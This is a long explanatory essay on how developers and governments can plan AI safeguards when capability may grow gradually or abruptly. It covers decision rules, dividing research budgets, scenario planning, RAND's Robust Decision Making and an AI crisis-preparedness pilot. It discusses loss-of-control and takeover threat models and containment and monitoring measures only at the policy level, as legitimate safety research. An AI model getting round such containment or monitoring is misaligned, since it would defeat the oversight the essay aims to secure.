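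A developer may also refuse to assign a numerical loss to the catastrophe. Wald noted that some errors lead to loss of life and others only to loss of money, and that in such cases it may be desirable to cap the probability of the first kind and then choose among the remaining procedures. If the chance of catastrophe under abrupt growth is capped at 5%, the gradual-growth safeguard is ruled out, and the robust one is best under both minimax rules, using the ordinary losses in the original table. A cap of 2% leaves only the abrupt-growth safeguard. With a cap, the developer doesn't have to estimate *p* or assign a loss to extinction. But it must still judge whether a safeguard that nobody has tried on such a model would fail 1% or 3% of the time, and evidence for that is no easier to find.

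## When is it better to prepare for one path only?

A developer choosing from the original loss table should tailor its safeguard to one path only when it is fairly sure that path is coming. But people can have good reason to prepare for a path they think unlikely if nearly everyone else is preparing for the other.

### The case for working on abrupt growth

Cotton-Barratt and Ord made this argument in *Strategic considerations about different speeds of AI takeoff* (2014). They defined takeoff as the time between the first AI of roughly human ability and AI that far exceeds people in almost all areas. A slow takeoff might last years or decades, and a fast one months, weeks or days. A fast takeoff would be abrupt growth for a developer that checks its models twice a year.

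Cotton-Barratt and Ord thought a slow takeoff was probably safer. Safety researchers don't know what form advanced AI will take, so some of their present work may be useless. In a slow takeoff they would have time to study the real threat, which could make their work several times more valuable. Concern would also have time to spread through society, which might lead to hundreds of times as much safety work as people had done before. Competitors could also catch up with the leading developer, so a flaw in any one system would be less likely to decide the outcome, though Cotton-Barratt and Ord weren't sure that having many rivals would be good overall.

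Even so, they concluded that safety researchers should generally concentrate on fast takeoffs. An extra year of research now should make more difference if growth is fast, because today's research may then be most of what anyone has to use. If growth is slow, many more people will join the work later, and today's research will be a small part of the total.

In the forum thread under Cotton-Barratt and Ord's essay, one reader thought a fast takeoff too unlikely to justify the focus on it, and suggested preparing for growth over a few years, since takeoff speeds lie on a range. The reader also warned that a world with many AI powers could bring arms races, and that the first people to shape society's approach to a slow takeoff might have lasting influence. The last objection is the most damaging, because it means that later researchers, however many there are, can't fully replace early work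 on the slow path. The reply was that the right focus depends on how likely each scenario is and how much leverage a person has in it, and that someone should quantify both.

### Dividing a research budget

Suppose abrupt growth has a 20% chance. Other funders already spend 90 units on research for the gradual path and 10 on research for the abrupt one. A new funder has 20 units to add.

The example needs a rule for how quickly returns diminish. Cotton-Barratt argued that when nobody knows how hard a problem is, the expected benefits of working on it often grow with the logarithm of the resources spent. If a problem might take ten units of work or ten thousand, each doubling of effort has a roughly similar chance of being the one that solves it. *Estimating the cost-effectiveness of research*, which summarises his series of posts, describes this as often a reasonable first approximation for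 whole fields as well. With *G* for total effort on the gradual path and *A* for total effort on the abrupt one, the value of all the research is then:

0.8 × ln(*G*) + 0.2 × ln(*A*)

Under this rule, one more unit of effort on a path is worth roughly the path's probability divided by the effort already there. An extra unit is therefore worth 0.8/90, or about 0.009, on the gradual path and 0.2/10, or 0.02, on the abrupt one. The funder should put the first 12.5 of its 20 units into the abrupt path, which brings total effort there to 22.5 units and makes an extra unit worth the same on both paths. It should split the other 7.5 in proportion to the probabilities, with 6 for the gradual path and 1.5 for the abrupt one.

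| How the funder spends its 20 units | Value added |
|---|---|
| All on the gradual path | 0.161 |
| 16 on gradual, 4 on abrupt | 0.198 |
| All on the abrupt path | 0.220 |
| 6 on gradual, 14 on abrupt | 0.227 |

The best split puts 70% of the new money into the abrupt path, which has a 20% chance. This brings the field's totals to 96 units for the gradual path and 24 for the abrupt path, matching their probabilities of 80% and 20%. A funder with 12.5 units or less does best by spending everything on the abrupt path.

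This result depends on others spending less on the abrupt path than its probability warrants. If abrupt growth had a 10% chance, existing spending would already match the odds, and the funder should split its money 18 to 2 in favour of the gradual path. At 5%, it should spend nothing on the abrupt path.

But Cotton-Barratt and Ord's argument is mainly about work that nobody has done yet. Suppose that, if growth is gradual, others will add 900 units of effort to the gradual path before the danger arrives. The funder should then count 990 units on that path instead of 90, which makes the funder's first unit worth about 25 times as much on the abrupt path. The abrupt path would need only a 1% chance of occurring to be the better place to start. This is a good answer to the objection that a fast takeoff is too unlikely, provided that later work can substitute for work done now.

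Another objection concerns the logarithm itself. In 2017, a reader asked whether the argument depends on how hopeful one is about each path. If success under abrupt growth is nearly hopeless, extra research on that path may hardly change the odds, and would do more good where the outcome is more uncertain. Someone replied in the thread that this calls for only a modest adjustment, since none of the arguments about how hard the problem is seem very robust.

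The answer also depended on how the chance of success rose with effort. Suppose the chance is *x*/(*x* + 100), where *x* is total effort. Plotted against the logarithm of effort, this is an S-shaped curve, steepest at 100 units, where the chance is 50%. But each unit of effort still adds more early on, even on a path where success is unlikely. One more unit raises the chance by about 0.8 of a percentage point when total effort is 10, and by only 0.25 when it is 100.

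The objection is stronger when a project needs a lot of resources before it provides any benefit. If a containment system for abrupt growth takes 50 units to build and is useless until complete, adding 14 units to the existing 10 achieves nothing.

Success may also be worth more on one path than on the other. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a rough research note, applies this idea to arrival dates, comparing a world in which AI fully automates AI research by the end of 2027 with one in which it does so by the end of 2035. The note estimates that, if humanity avoids an AI takeover, the future is 30% to 50% more valuable in the later case, mainly because a handful of people are less likely to end up controlling nearly everything. It describes many of its inputs as guesses and says its ranking could easily have been different on another day. Still, if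 success on the gradual path were worth 50% more in the budget example, the funder's best split would be about 13 for the gradual path and 7 for the abrupt one.

### When the general measure is too weak

Specialising can also mean preparing for the likelier path and accepting failure on the other. Suppose there is an 80% chance that growth will be gradual. A specialised measure succeeds half the time if growth is gradual and never if it is abrupt. A general measure succeeds 5% of the time on either path. The specialised measure then has a 40% chance of success overall, compared with 5% for the general one.

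The specialised measure would still be better at any probability of gradual growth above 10%. If that probability were 80%, a general measure would have to succeed more than 40% of the time on both paths to be the better choice. A broad statement of safety principles, for example, applies to every model at any speed of growth, but it may prevent very little harm. A developer that looked only at the worst case would choose the general measure here, because a 5% chance of success is better than none, but that measure would fail 95% of the time on either path.

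If the two measures don't compete for money or staff, the developer should use both. If they succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is 43%. The general measure is worth adding, but it would be unwise to rely on it alone.

This case for specialising depends heavily on the 80%. People may be tempted to settle on gradual growth because they know what to do on that path. In the interview *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), Ord discussed a similar temptation in forecasting when AGI will arrive. He compared a minister for AI to the leaders of a town near a volcano, where some experts expect an eruption within a year and others expect none for at least ten years. The leaders can't simply pick the forecast they prefer. They need an evacuation plan in case the volcano erupts before they can build earthworks to divert the lava, and they should also start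 on the earthworks in case there is time to finish them.

### A field can divide its work, but an operator has one procedure

A town can give the two jobs to different people, and Ord recommends the same for AI. He wants governments and the safety community to make sure somebody is preparing for each plausible timeframe, but he doesn't think each person has to prepare for all of them. He thinks it is a mistake to act as though one date were certain and let everyone else plan for it too.

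People who agree on the probabilities may still do best to prepare for different cases. Delaney, in *What timelines to act on*, suggests that staff at leading AI developers and in key government roles should focus more on very short timelines, and high-school students on longer ones. Forethought finds it plausible that experienced researchers who can start immediately should concentrate on the early case, while funders should focus closer to 2035, because it is hard to spend tens of billions of dollars well in a hurry.

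Minimising regret is a poor goal for someone in this position, and Ord lists it among the common mistakes. People fear spending years on a project that AI then makes obsolete, but feeling like a "chump" afterwards doesn't show that the decision was wrong. If a five-year project has a 50% chance of coming too late but would otherwise achieve ten times as much as the alternative, it is still worth five times as much as the alternative in expectation. A researcher who prepared for the wrong path has lost some years of work, but colleagues who prepared for the other path can carry on.

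An operator running an AI system has one set of rules in force at any time for who may use the model, what the model may connect to and when training must stop. It can't contain the same model strictly in case growth is abrupt and, at the same time, loosely in case growth is gradual. It can combine several protections, but together they form a single procedure that has to cope with whichever path occurs. If that procedure fails on the abrupt path, a better one in a research paper helps only if the operator can put it into force in time.

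The budget example and the loss table don't conflict, because they describe different choices. In the budget example, effort on each path has diminishing returns, and the funder can move money one unit at a time. In the loss table, the developer adopts one whole safeguard and bears its loss on the path that occurs. A large developer faces both choices. It can divide its research budget between paths, as a field does, but the procedure for its newest model still has to be acceptable on both.

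Having several operators each prepare for a different path works for research, where one group's discovery can help everyone. It works badly for procedures if a catastrophe at any one company harms everyone, because one company's preparation does little to protect the public from failures at the others. Suppose five developers run similar models and growth is abrupt. In the earlier invented example, the chance of catastrophe is 10% at a company prepared for gradual growth, 3% at one with the robust safeguard and 1% at one prepared for abrupt growth. If the companies fail independently, the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 35% when four prepare for gradual growth and one for abrupt growth, about 14% when all five use the robust safeguard, and about 5% when all five prepare for abrupt growth.

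### Can anyone choose the path?

The examples so far have treated the probability of each path as fixed. Cotton-Barratt and Ord thought that people could change it, and that anyone who can should generally push towards slow growth. They therefore concluded that technical researchers may reasonably assume a fast takeoff when choosing projects, but people who set strategy shouldn't, because their decisions may affect how likely a fast takeoff is.

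Suppose there is a 20% chance that growth is abrupt, and the chance of a good outcome is 60% if growth is gradual and 20% if it is abrupt. Research that raises the chance of a good outcome under abrupt growth from 20% to 30% adds 2 percentage points to the overall chance of a good outcome. A policy that cuts the probability of abrupt growth from 20% to 15% also adds 2 points. A strategist who assumed growth would be abrupt would see no value in the policy.

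The same action can look good or bad depending on whether the strategist takes the speed of takeoff as given. Cotton-Barratt and Ord gave the example of AI modelled on the brain. It would probably be hard to understand and control, which would make it a bad kind of AI to have in a fast takeoff. But because it is opaque, it might be worse at redesigning itself, which would make a fast takeoff less likely. They thought this might be reason enough to prefer it.

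Another proposal is to develop advanced AI sooner. In 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that many people at the company thought it would be safest for advanced AI to arrive soon and then improve slowly, a combination called short timelines and slow takeoff. Supporters add that growth should be continuous, so that each model can help make the next one safe and regulators can respond to real systems.

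The case for developing powerful AI early depends largely on hardware. If AI development paused for ten years while chips kept improving, whoever resumed it could scale up very quickly using the computing power that had accumulated. This unused computing power is called a compute overhang, and developing AI sooner would leave less of it. Supporters also argued that agreement would be easier while only a few companies, all of them Western, led the field. They thought a month of safety research with powerful AI to study was worth more than a month beforehand. If moving faster removes six months of preparation but adds three months of research once powerful AI exists, each of those three months must be worth more than two of the earlier ones for safety research to benefit.

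Even supporters of the proposal accept that a late, slow takeoff would be better than an early, slow one. The proposal therefore depends on early arrival making slow growth more likely, but Forethought expects the reverse. If each improvement in AI is difficult and expensive, AI will arrive later and grow more slowly. Forethought also expects AI to automate software research before chip design and chip production, which are slower ways to improve AI, so an early takeoff would rely mainly on software research, the fastest of the three.

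Critics have also pointed out that no company can choose a slow takeoff, because the speed depends mostly on the technology. A company can speed up its own work, but whether that helps depends on what will limit growth later, which is a guess. Using up chips early might make growth more gradual if chips are the limit, but not if ideas are. METR tentatively estimates that help from AI explains most of Anthropic's recent acceleration. This counts against the hardware argument, because it suggests that research by AI systems can make growth more abrupt even without a stock of idle chips.

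Time before takeoff is also valuable. Some research takes years no matter how many people work on it, and people need time to accept new ideas. A company that gives up that time for a slower takeoff can't get it back if takeoff turns out to be fast.

Holding AI back carries a real risk of creating an overhang. Ord, who favours a moratorium on superintelligence, accepts that computing power could accumulate during one and leave many developers just below the limit, ready to race once the moratorium ended. He suggests also restricting the few companies that make crucial chipmaking equipment, and thinks a long moratorium might become easier to maintain as investors lost interest. Nobody has tested either effect on AI.

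## How can a plan be tested against many futures?

The loss tables for choosing a safeguard covered only two paths, but a real plan has to allow for many more. Computing power may grow quickly or slowly, a new training method may or may not produce a leap, and containment may hold or leak. Nobody can work out the losses for every combination by hand, let alone agree on how likely each one is.

Planners in other fields test plans against many futures in two main ways. Some write a few contrasting stories about the future and ask managers what they would do in each. Others build a computer model and run a plan through hundreds or thousands of futures to find out where it fails.

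### Shell's scenarios

The oil company Shell made the first method famous. Pierre Wack, who headed its scenario team for part of the 1970s, wrote in *Scenarios* (1985) that forecasts had worked reasonably well in the stable 1950s and 1960s, but that from the early 1970s errors became more frequent and were sometimes enormous. A company that builds refineries to suit one forecast of the oil price can lose a lot if that forecast is badly wrong.

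Shell's planners began describing several possible futures instead of one. They sent their first oil-price scenarios to senior executives by mid-1971, according to a history of the work that Salzburg Global distributes. Around the same time, the company brought in Wack, a former magazine editor, to try to interest those executives. He concentrated on telling plausible stories about how the world around Shell might develop.

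One such story concerned the Gulf states. Polytechnique Insights' *How Shell anticipated the 1973 oil crisis* describes how the planners saw that these states would become the most influential suppliers, so the price of oil would depend on their political choices as well as on reserves and drilling. Bargaining power might soon shift from buyers to sellers. Wack wanted to change the assumptions managers acted on. Managers who have always assumed that oil is plentiful and cheap will make decisions that are sensible under that assumption, and one more forecast is unlikely to change their minds.

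In late 1973, Arab producers cut supplies and the oil price roughly quadrupled within months. Shell (2013) credits its scenarios with gains "running into the billions of dollars" from decisions to sell refineries and other installations or not to replace them.

This is weak evidence that the method works. The figure comes from Shell itself, in a history celebrating forty years of its scenarios, and nobody knows what the company would have done without them. The evidence also covers only one firm and one shock. If many companies had tried many planning methods in 1971, some would have come through 1973 well by luck, and people would now be studying those companies' methods.

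Admirers of the method also make two claims that don't fit together easily. Harvard Business Review (2013) maintained that Shell's scenarios were never really about predicting the future, yet they are famous because the planners partly foresaw a crisis. If the scenarios help by making managers more flexible, the evidence for that would be better decisions in futures nobody had described, not a successful prediction. In *A History of Energy and Societal Scenarios for a World in Transition*, Jefferson (2022) looks back on fifty years of such work at Shell and elsewhere and makes the smaller claim that alternative scenarios help to show opportunities, obstacles and conflicts between goals.

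Shell's use of scenarios for decades also does not show that they improved its investments. *Ghost in a Shell*, a historical study, argues that scenarios also helped the company to present itself as virtuous and to respond to its fear of new state regulation. *Four decades of business scenarios*, a veteran futurist's review, found that where scenarios did influence business decisions, the team that wrote them had stayed together to act on them. By that account, a government that commissions a set of AI scenarios and then disbands the team should expect little from them.

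### Running one plan through hundreds of futures

Even a good set of scenarios tests a plan against only a few futures. It can show that the plan fails in one of them, but not how much milder that future would have to be for the plan to succeed. Someone also has to choose the scenarios, and Lempert, Popper and colleagues (2013) note in *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* that using a handful to represent a great many futures can look arbitrary or biased.

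Robust Decision Making, a RAND method, also uses contrasting futures but generates them by computer. Analysts start with a plan and search for the futures in which it fails. In the usual approach, they start with a best estimate of the future and look for the plan that suits it. When people dispute that estimate, they may argue about the forecast instead of the plan, or choose a plan that fails if the forecast is wrong.

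RAND used the method in 2007 with the Inland Empire Utilities Agency, a wholesale water supplier in a fast-growing part of Southern California. The agency's 2005 plan, which did not account for climate change, was to increase its use of groundwater by 75% and of recycled water by 600%.

The people involved first frame the decision by settling their goals, possible actions and uncertainties. The agency counted its plan as failing in any future where the total cost, including the cost of water shortages, was at least 20% higher than in the best-estimate case. This is a fixed limit on loss, which Mogensen and Thorstad prefer to a limit on regret.

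Next, analysts run the plan through many futures. RAND's model had six uncertain quantities, including the future climate, the price of imported water and the agency's ability to meet its recycling targets. Each future was one combination of values. The 2005 plan failed in nearly 120 of a representative sample of 200 futures running to 2030.

The third step, called scenario discovery, looks for what the failures have in common. A list of 120 bad futures is of little use to a manager, but a short description of them is. Here, statistical analysis traced the high costs to three conditions that had to occur together:

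- precipitation fell by 10% or more
- the share of it soaking into the region's aquifers fell by 3% or more
- climate change reduced imported water by more than expected

If any of the three was missing, the plan should do reasonably well, so the agency knew specifically what to watch for and design against.

Analysts then compare ways to fix the weakness, and the agency revises the plan and tests it again. RAND tested both fixed plans, which set a 25-year schedule of investments, and adaptive ones. Under an adaptive plan, the agency would check every five years whether the gap between projected supply and demand had grown past a set size, and take corrective action if it had.

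| Plan | Futures, out of 200, in which it failed |
|---|---|
| 2005 plan, fixed | nearly 120 |
| 2005 plan with five-yearly checks and updates | about 30 |
| The same with more recycling and more storage of surplus water | 25 |
| 2005 plan with every near-term improvement, fixed | almost none |

Most of the gain came from the checks, which removed about 90 failures without any new construction at the start. The extra recycling and storage removed only about five more. RAND had no good cost data for this comparison, so it ranked the plans by how hard they would be to carry out. The agency chose the third plan, accepting 25 failures, because the fourth would have been much harder to carry out.

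A plan that fails in 120 of 200 futures doesn't have a 60% chance of failing, because the sample covers the range of assumptions without weighting them by likelihood. If the three conditions account for most of the failures, they must occur together in about half the sample, so many of the sampled futures are dry. Someone who thought such a climate unlikely could accept every run of the model and still keep the 2005 plan. The main advantage of this analysis over a forecast is that it shows exactly which belief the choice depends on.

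The count for the adaptive plans also depends on the simulated agency noticing the gap and acting on it every time. A real agency may fail to do so, for example if it has a budget crisis in the year of the check.

RAND says the exercise helped the agency win agreement even from customers who doubted climate change, and that many other water agencies have since adopted the method. Like Shell's, this account comes from the method's own developers. Lempert (2019), in *Robust Decision Making (RDM)*, says that fuller evaluation is still needed of whether the method improves decisions. The case for it so far rests mostly on its logic and on examples where it revealed a weakness that a single forecast had hidden.

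### Plans with branches

Planners call a series of such checks and planned changes an adaptive pathway. The best-known example is Thames Estuary 2100, the British Environment Agency's plan for protecting London and the estuary from tidal floods. Because sea level at the end of the century is uncertain and a new barrier is expensive, the plan starts with maintaining and raising the existing defences and keeps several larger works open for later, including a new barrier downstream. The agency monitors sea level and other indicators and can bring decisions forward or put them off.

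The deadline for a decision depends on how long the present defences will last and how long the next ones will take to build. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that the existing barrier can withstand another 60 centimetres of sea-level rise and that a replacement takes 25 years to plan and build. If the sea rises by one centimetre a year, the barrier lasts 60 years and the agency has 35 years to decide. At two centimetres a year, the barrier lasts 30 years and the agency has five years to decide.

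A developer could plan AI safeguards in the same way, with capability in place of sea level. But the sea rises slowly and gauges measure it well, which may not be true of AI capability. Monitoring also costs money every year, even when nothing happens. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, warns that without steady investment, monitoring systems decay into periodic check-ins that give no early warning.

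### A pilot for AI crises

In *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, a small pilot published in August, Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) asked what a government would need to be able to do in an AI crisis, whichever crisis came. Defence planners call this capabilities-based planning, where a capability is something an organisation can do. According to the paper, nobody had seriously applied it to AI before. Here, "response capability" means what a government can do, as distinct from what AI systems can do.

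The pilot covered four classes of threat: loss of control over AI systems, concentration of power, AI-assisted biological attack and AI-assisted cyberattack. For each class, the researchers chose three yes-or-no questions and looked for a scenario to fit each of the eight combinations of answers. For loss of control, the questions were whether a few actors or many held the AI, whether the harm was tangible, and whether AI systems had already begun to improve themselves. When several scenarios fitted one combination, the researchers chose the most severe.

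The purpose was to choose a wide range of scenarios instead of only the most likely ones, and to show how they were chosen. A planner who collects scenarios by hand may end up with many versions of the same threat. For example, US emergency planners once derived a national list of response capabilities from 15 scenarios, 12 of them about terrorism.

The researchers described each response capability as an action on a target, such as cutting off an AI system already in use. For each scenario, they asked whether the action would be relevant, whether a competent government could improvise it in time, and whether anything else could replace it. They also scored its effectiveness and side effects on three-point scales. A government can then apply whichever decision rule it likes by counting the scenarios in which a response capability passes.

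| Rule | A response capability passes in a scenario if it |
|---|---|
| No-regret | helps at least partly, without severe side effects |
| Decisive-only | changes the course of the crisis, without severe side effects |
| Do-no-harm | helps at least partly and costs only money and effort |
| Load-bearing | helps at least partly and has no realistic substitute |
| Worst-case | passes the load-bearing rule in a scenario that threatens human existence |

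Four of the five rules gave nearly the same ranking. Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries came at or near the top. If this held up in a full study, a government could start on those two before settling how much risk it will accept.

The decisive-only rule was the exception. Mobilising institutions passed it in only 4% of scenarios, while cutting off deployed systems rose to 32%, the highest share of any response capability. Mobilising institutions helps a little in almost every crisis but seldom stops one, whereas cutting off deployed systems is irrelevant or insufficient in most crises but sometimes ends them. A government that counted only how often a measure helps would choose to mobilise institutions and might neglect the ability to cut off systems, leaving it reliant on a general measure that is too weak.

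The other rules agree partly because their definitions overlap. Any measure that passes the do-no-harm test in a scenario also passes the no-regret test there, and any that passes the worst-case test also passes the load-bearing test. A measure that rarely counts as no-regret therefore can't do well under do-no-harm. Because of this overlap, the rules' agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent rules would be. None of these rules computes a largest loss or a largest regret, although Mengesha and colleagues call the load-bearing rule "minimax".

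A second result is that the measures depend on one another. In some loss-of-control scenarios, up to 12 of the 13 rated response capabilities helped and had no substitute, so lacking any one of them could make a government's whole response fail. The number was much smaller for biological attack. The team also judged that in most cases a government could not improvise what it needed, especially where the action involved AI companies' own infrastructure. If both judgements are right, acquiring response capabilities one at a time in rank order is a poor strategy for loss of control, because a government that has eleven of the twelve capabilities it needs may still achieve almost nothing.

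Mengesha and colleagues rightly treat these results as tentative. They rated only 13 of the 65 response capabilities they had identified, rated each of those at most twice, and did the rating themselves instead of asking a panel of experts. No state has dealt with most of these crises, so the effectiveness scores are informed guesses. They point out that giving every scenario equal weight is not neutral, because the mix of scenarios then determines which kinds count most. The method also does not specify what should prompt a government to invest, or establish which capabilities a particular government already has. The number of scenarios is unclear too, since the design implies 32 but the paper refers to 28 in one place and 29 in another.

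The bias in the collection matters most when choosing between safeguards for gradual and abrupt growth. The team compared its scenarios with five possible worlds for 2030 that the British government had published in June. Every scenario could happen in at least two of these worlds, but the scenarios fit "Take-off" much better than "Slow Burn", in which most of them couldn't happen. The pilot therefore provides some evidence about what a government would need if AI advances quickly, but little about whether the same preparations would be worth their cost if it doesn't.

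### Measures worth having on any timeline

In RAND's 2026 report on forecasting AGI, Sarma and colleagues propose a simpler test that needs no scenario library, which is to check whether a policy makes sense only for some arrival dates. Technical expertise in government, the means to evaluate AI systems and track trends, and forums for international coordination are useful whether transformative AI arrives in 2030, in 2050 or through an entirely different method. Other policies depend on timing. Aggressive near-term safety requirements make sense if AGI is close, while waiting to see how AI affects jobs before adjusting policy makes sense if it is far off. Policies that depend on timing may still be right, but anyone who adopts them should say which date they assume and when they will reconsider.

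The report also examines a common argument for preparing early, which is that preparing too little does more harm than preparing too much. Supporters say that if transformative AI arrives in the early 2030s and nobody is ready, developers may release dangerous systems without safeguards. If it arrives in 2050 instead, governments will only have paid early for skilled staff and testing facilities, which are useful anyway.

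Opponents reply that over-preparing does harm that is harder to see. Money spent on speculative dangers can't be spent on present ones. Badly designed rules favour large companies that can afford to comply, obstruct defensive uses of AI and discourage research, and nobody can count the inventions that never happened. The argument for preparing could justify almost any spending on precaution if taken far enough, because someone can always point to a catastrophe that one more measure might prevent.

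The dispute is hard to settle in general because the downsides vary so much between measures. Starting an evaluation team ten years too early costs some salaries, while passing a strict licensing law ten years too early may change who is able to develop AI at all. Even when under-preparing is clearly worse than over-preparing, the probability of abrupt growth still matters. In the original loss table, preparing only for gradual growth was the best choice if abrupt growth was unlikely enough.

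Sarma and colleagues recommend looking for actions that are valuable in every scenario. For security and safety, however, they advise governments to assume the shorter of the plausible timelines, because being unprepared for a dangerous capability is much worse than starting a testing programme too early. They concede that if the shortest forecasts are right, many of the preparations they recommend won't be ready in time. For example, a testing institute that takes five years to build would be useful in 2035 and in 2050, but it wouldn't help with a danger that arrives within two years.

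### Low-regret policies and resilience

The Institute for Progress, a US think tank, applied a similar idea to the automation of AI research. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies had asked the US government to help build the means to "pace" such automation. Fist, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*, responded in August with 23 proposals that they called low-regret. They wanted any measure to meet five tests:

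- It targets only AI development that could lead to serious and irreversible harm.
- It slows the spread of existing AI as little as possible, and ideally speeds it up.
- It costs little, or brings clear benefits, even if automated research and its dangers prove unlikely.
- It doesn't systematically put more cautious companies and countries at a disadvantage.
- It doesn't create a regulator that others are likely to misuse.

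One proposal would give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's AI testing body, at least $84 million a year and direct access to senior officials. The Institute for Progress had earlier suggested a staff of 184. A government with more people who understand AI is better off whether capability grows gradually or abruptly. A second proposal would have the center draw up guidelines for very rapid growth in capability, including thresholds of unacceptable risk, required levels of human oversight, and plans for moving researchers and computing power into safety work. Nobody would have to adopt the guidelines now, but officials and companies would have thought about the aftermath of a leap before it came, much as Wack wanted Shell's managers to do.

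The tests mostly concern what happens if the danger does not materialise. They limit the cost, the delay and the scope for abuse, but none assesses how much harm a measure would prevent if growth were abrupt. They cover only the gradual column of the regret table, so a measure could be cheap, popular and harmless and still leave people badly exposed. Fist and colleagues present their proposals as preparation for stronger action, which is a fair answer as long as someone can take that action in time.

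People also differ about what they would regret. Several of the proposals aim to extend the US lead over China by tightening controls on chips and adding electrical capacity for data centres. The think tank argues that a longer lead would give the US more time to manage the risks. A reader who thinks international rivalry is the main danger might regret those measures on every path. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, a summary for a general audience, Fist and colleagues say they aren't certain that the benefits of pacing outweigh its drawbacks.

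*AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, recommends some of the same measures despite a very different forecast. It argues that AI will change society over decades, as electricity did, because organisations are slow to adopt new technology. It calls for resilience, which means preparing before harm occurs so that it does less damage. Examples include stronger cyber defences, technical expertise in government and better incident reporting. A hospital that can restore its records from backups is better protected against an attack, whether it comes from a criminal, a weak model or a very strong one.

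They prefer this to confining powerful AI to a few trusted developers. Such limits are hard to enforce once many people know how to build the technology, and they leave society relying on a few companies whose failure would affect everyone. They argue that the harm from a new capability also depends on obstacles in the world, and Sarma and colleagues cite them for this point. For example, a model that can find flaws in software is less dangerous where operators repair the flaws quickly.

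The Institute for Progress also wants more investment in cyber and biological defences, although it is preparing for AI research that may soon run largely without people. When two groups with opposite expectations support the same measure, the measure probably doesn't depend much on either forecast. But that agreement doesn't show that resilience would work against abrupt growth. Hospitals and power companies repair their systems as fast as budgets and procurement allow, which suits the slow change that Narayanan and Kapoor expect. After a leap in capability, attackers could have better tools within days, while defenders might need years to catch up.

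### What a robust result depends on

All these methods test a plan only against the futures that someone chose to include. RAND's own work on terrorism insurance shows how much one omission can matter. In 2007, the US Congress was considering whether to renew a federal guarantee for insurers, and wanted to know if it would save taxpayers money. The answer depended partly on how much a later Congress would compensate uninsured owners after a very large attack. The Congressional Budget Office and the Treasury assumed no compensation and concluded that the guarantee would cost money. RAND varied 17 assumptions over thousands of runs and found that the guarantee would save money at almost any other level of compensation.

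A small invented model shows the same thing for AI safeguards. As before, every doubling of inputs adds one point of capability, and inputs double every 12, 6, 3, 2 or 1 months. A new training method may also produce a one-off jump of 0, 1, 2 or 4 points between two tests. Combining the five growth rates with the four jump sizes gives 20 futures. The basic plan tests models every six months and uses containment that can handle a rise of up to three points between tests. One alternative tests every two months, and another still tests every six months but uses containment that can handle up to six points.

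| Plan | Failures in all 20 futures | Failures without the 4-point jump (15 futures) | Failures with no jumps (5 futures) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 11 | 6 | 1 |
| More frequent tests | 6 | 1 | 0 |
| Stronger containment | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Both improvements | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Stronger containment fails less often than frequent testing when the large jump is included, but more often when it is left out. With no jumps at all, neither improved plan fails, and the basic plan fails only when inputs double every month. Google DeepMind's assumption of approximate continuity amounts to leaving out the large jumps. An analyst who shared it could run this model in good faith and recommend frequent testing without noticing that the recommendation depended on that assumption.

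The perfect score in the last row is no more secure, since it covers only four futures. If the modeller adds a five-point jump, the plan with both improvements fails when inputs double every month, because capability then rises by seven points between tests.

Adding more futures doesn't solve the problem if the model is wrong about how AI progresses. RAND could base its water model on knowledge of how rain, soil and demand behave, but much less is known about AI progress. Sarma and colleagues note that single teams or individuals usually build the influential models, that nobody has systematically tried to reproduce their results, and that estimates of some key quantities span orders of magnitude. The safeguards are just as hard to model. In the invented example, containment copes with a rise of exactly three points or six, but no developer knows how large a rise its own containment would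 survive. If a model used the wrong figure for that limit, ten thousand runs would give precise but incorrect results about when the safeguards fail.

Even a weak model can expose a flaw in a plan. If the plan fails in a future that experts consider possible, its designers learn something even when they can't say how likely that future is. They learn much less if the plan succeeds in every run. Analysts can make that success more informative by reporting how far each assumption has to move before the plan fails, as with the five-point jump, and by asking people who distrust the plan to choose some of the futures.

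Mengesha's 2026 paper proposes a public authority that would do part of this for AI. It would keep a library of crisis scenarios, and AI companies, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would file their planned response to each, the thresholds that would trigger it and the resources they had set aside. The authority could then look for gaps, such as two organisations that each expect the other to shut a system down. An independent panel with changing members would choose the scenarios, so a company could not make its plan look robust by leaving out the cases where it was likely to fail.

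## What have armed forces learned from planning for one war or for many?

A computer model can show where a plan fails in theory, but not whether a real organisation would carry it out. Armed forces have written plans for uncertain wars for well over a century, and a few of those plans have been tested in a crisis. Some staffs prepared for one sequence of campaigns, some for several different wars, and some for no particular enemy.

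### Germany in 1914

Before the First World War, the German army expected to fight France in the west and Russia in the east at the same time. Russia would need longer to assemble its forces, so the General Staff intended to send most of the army west, defeat France quickly and then move troops east. This meant carrying millions of men and their supplies by rail, on a timetable that staff officers drew up in advance.

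On 1 August 1914, Kaiser Wilhelm II ordered the army and navy to prepare for war "in accordance with the mobilization plans", as reproduced in German History in Documents and Images' *The Kaiser's Order for German Mobilization (August 1, 1914)* (1914). The same day, officials in Berlin misread a vague message from the British foreign secretary and thought Germany might have to fight only Russia. According to HistoryNet, a popular history site, the delighted Kaiser then told his chief of staff, Helmuth von Moltke, to march the whole army east.

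Moltke replied that it could not be done. He said nobody could improvise the deployment of millions, and the troops would arrive as "a disorganized mob of armed men" without supplies. The existing arrangements had taken a year to complete. According to Historydraft's *Wrong Information*, a brief popular summary, he also warned that the French could attack from behind. The Kaiser still held the army back from Luxembourg until a telegram from King George V cleared up the misunderstanding, and then told Moltke he could do what he wanted.

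Moltke may have exaggerated. Hermann von Staab, who had run the army's railway section, later wrote a book arguing that the trains could have taken the troops east. But the General Staff had made any switch harder when it stopped updating its plan for a mainly eastern deployment in 1913. Maintaining a second timetable would have required new staff work every year to prepare for a war against Russia alone, which seemed very unlikely.

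The lack of an eastern plan did no harm that day, since the British offer was not real. But the western plan, which officers had designed to save time against two enemies, required the army to cross Belgium at once. German troops marched in three days after the order, which helped lead Britain to declare war.

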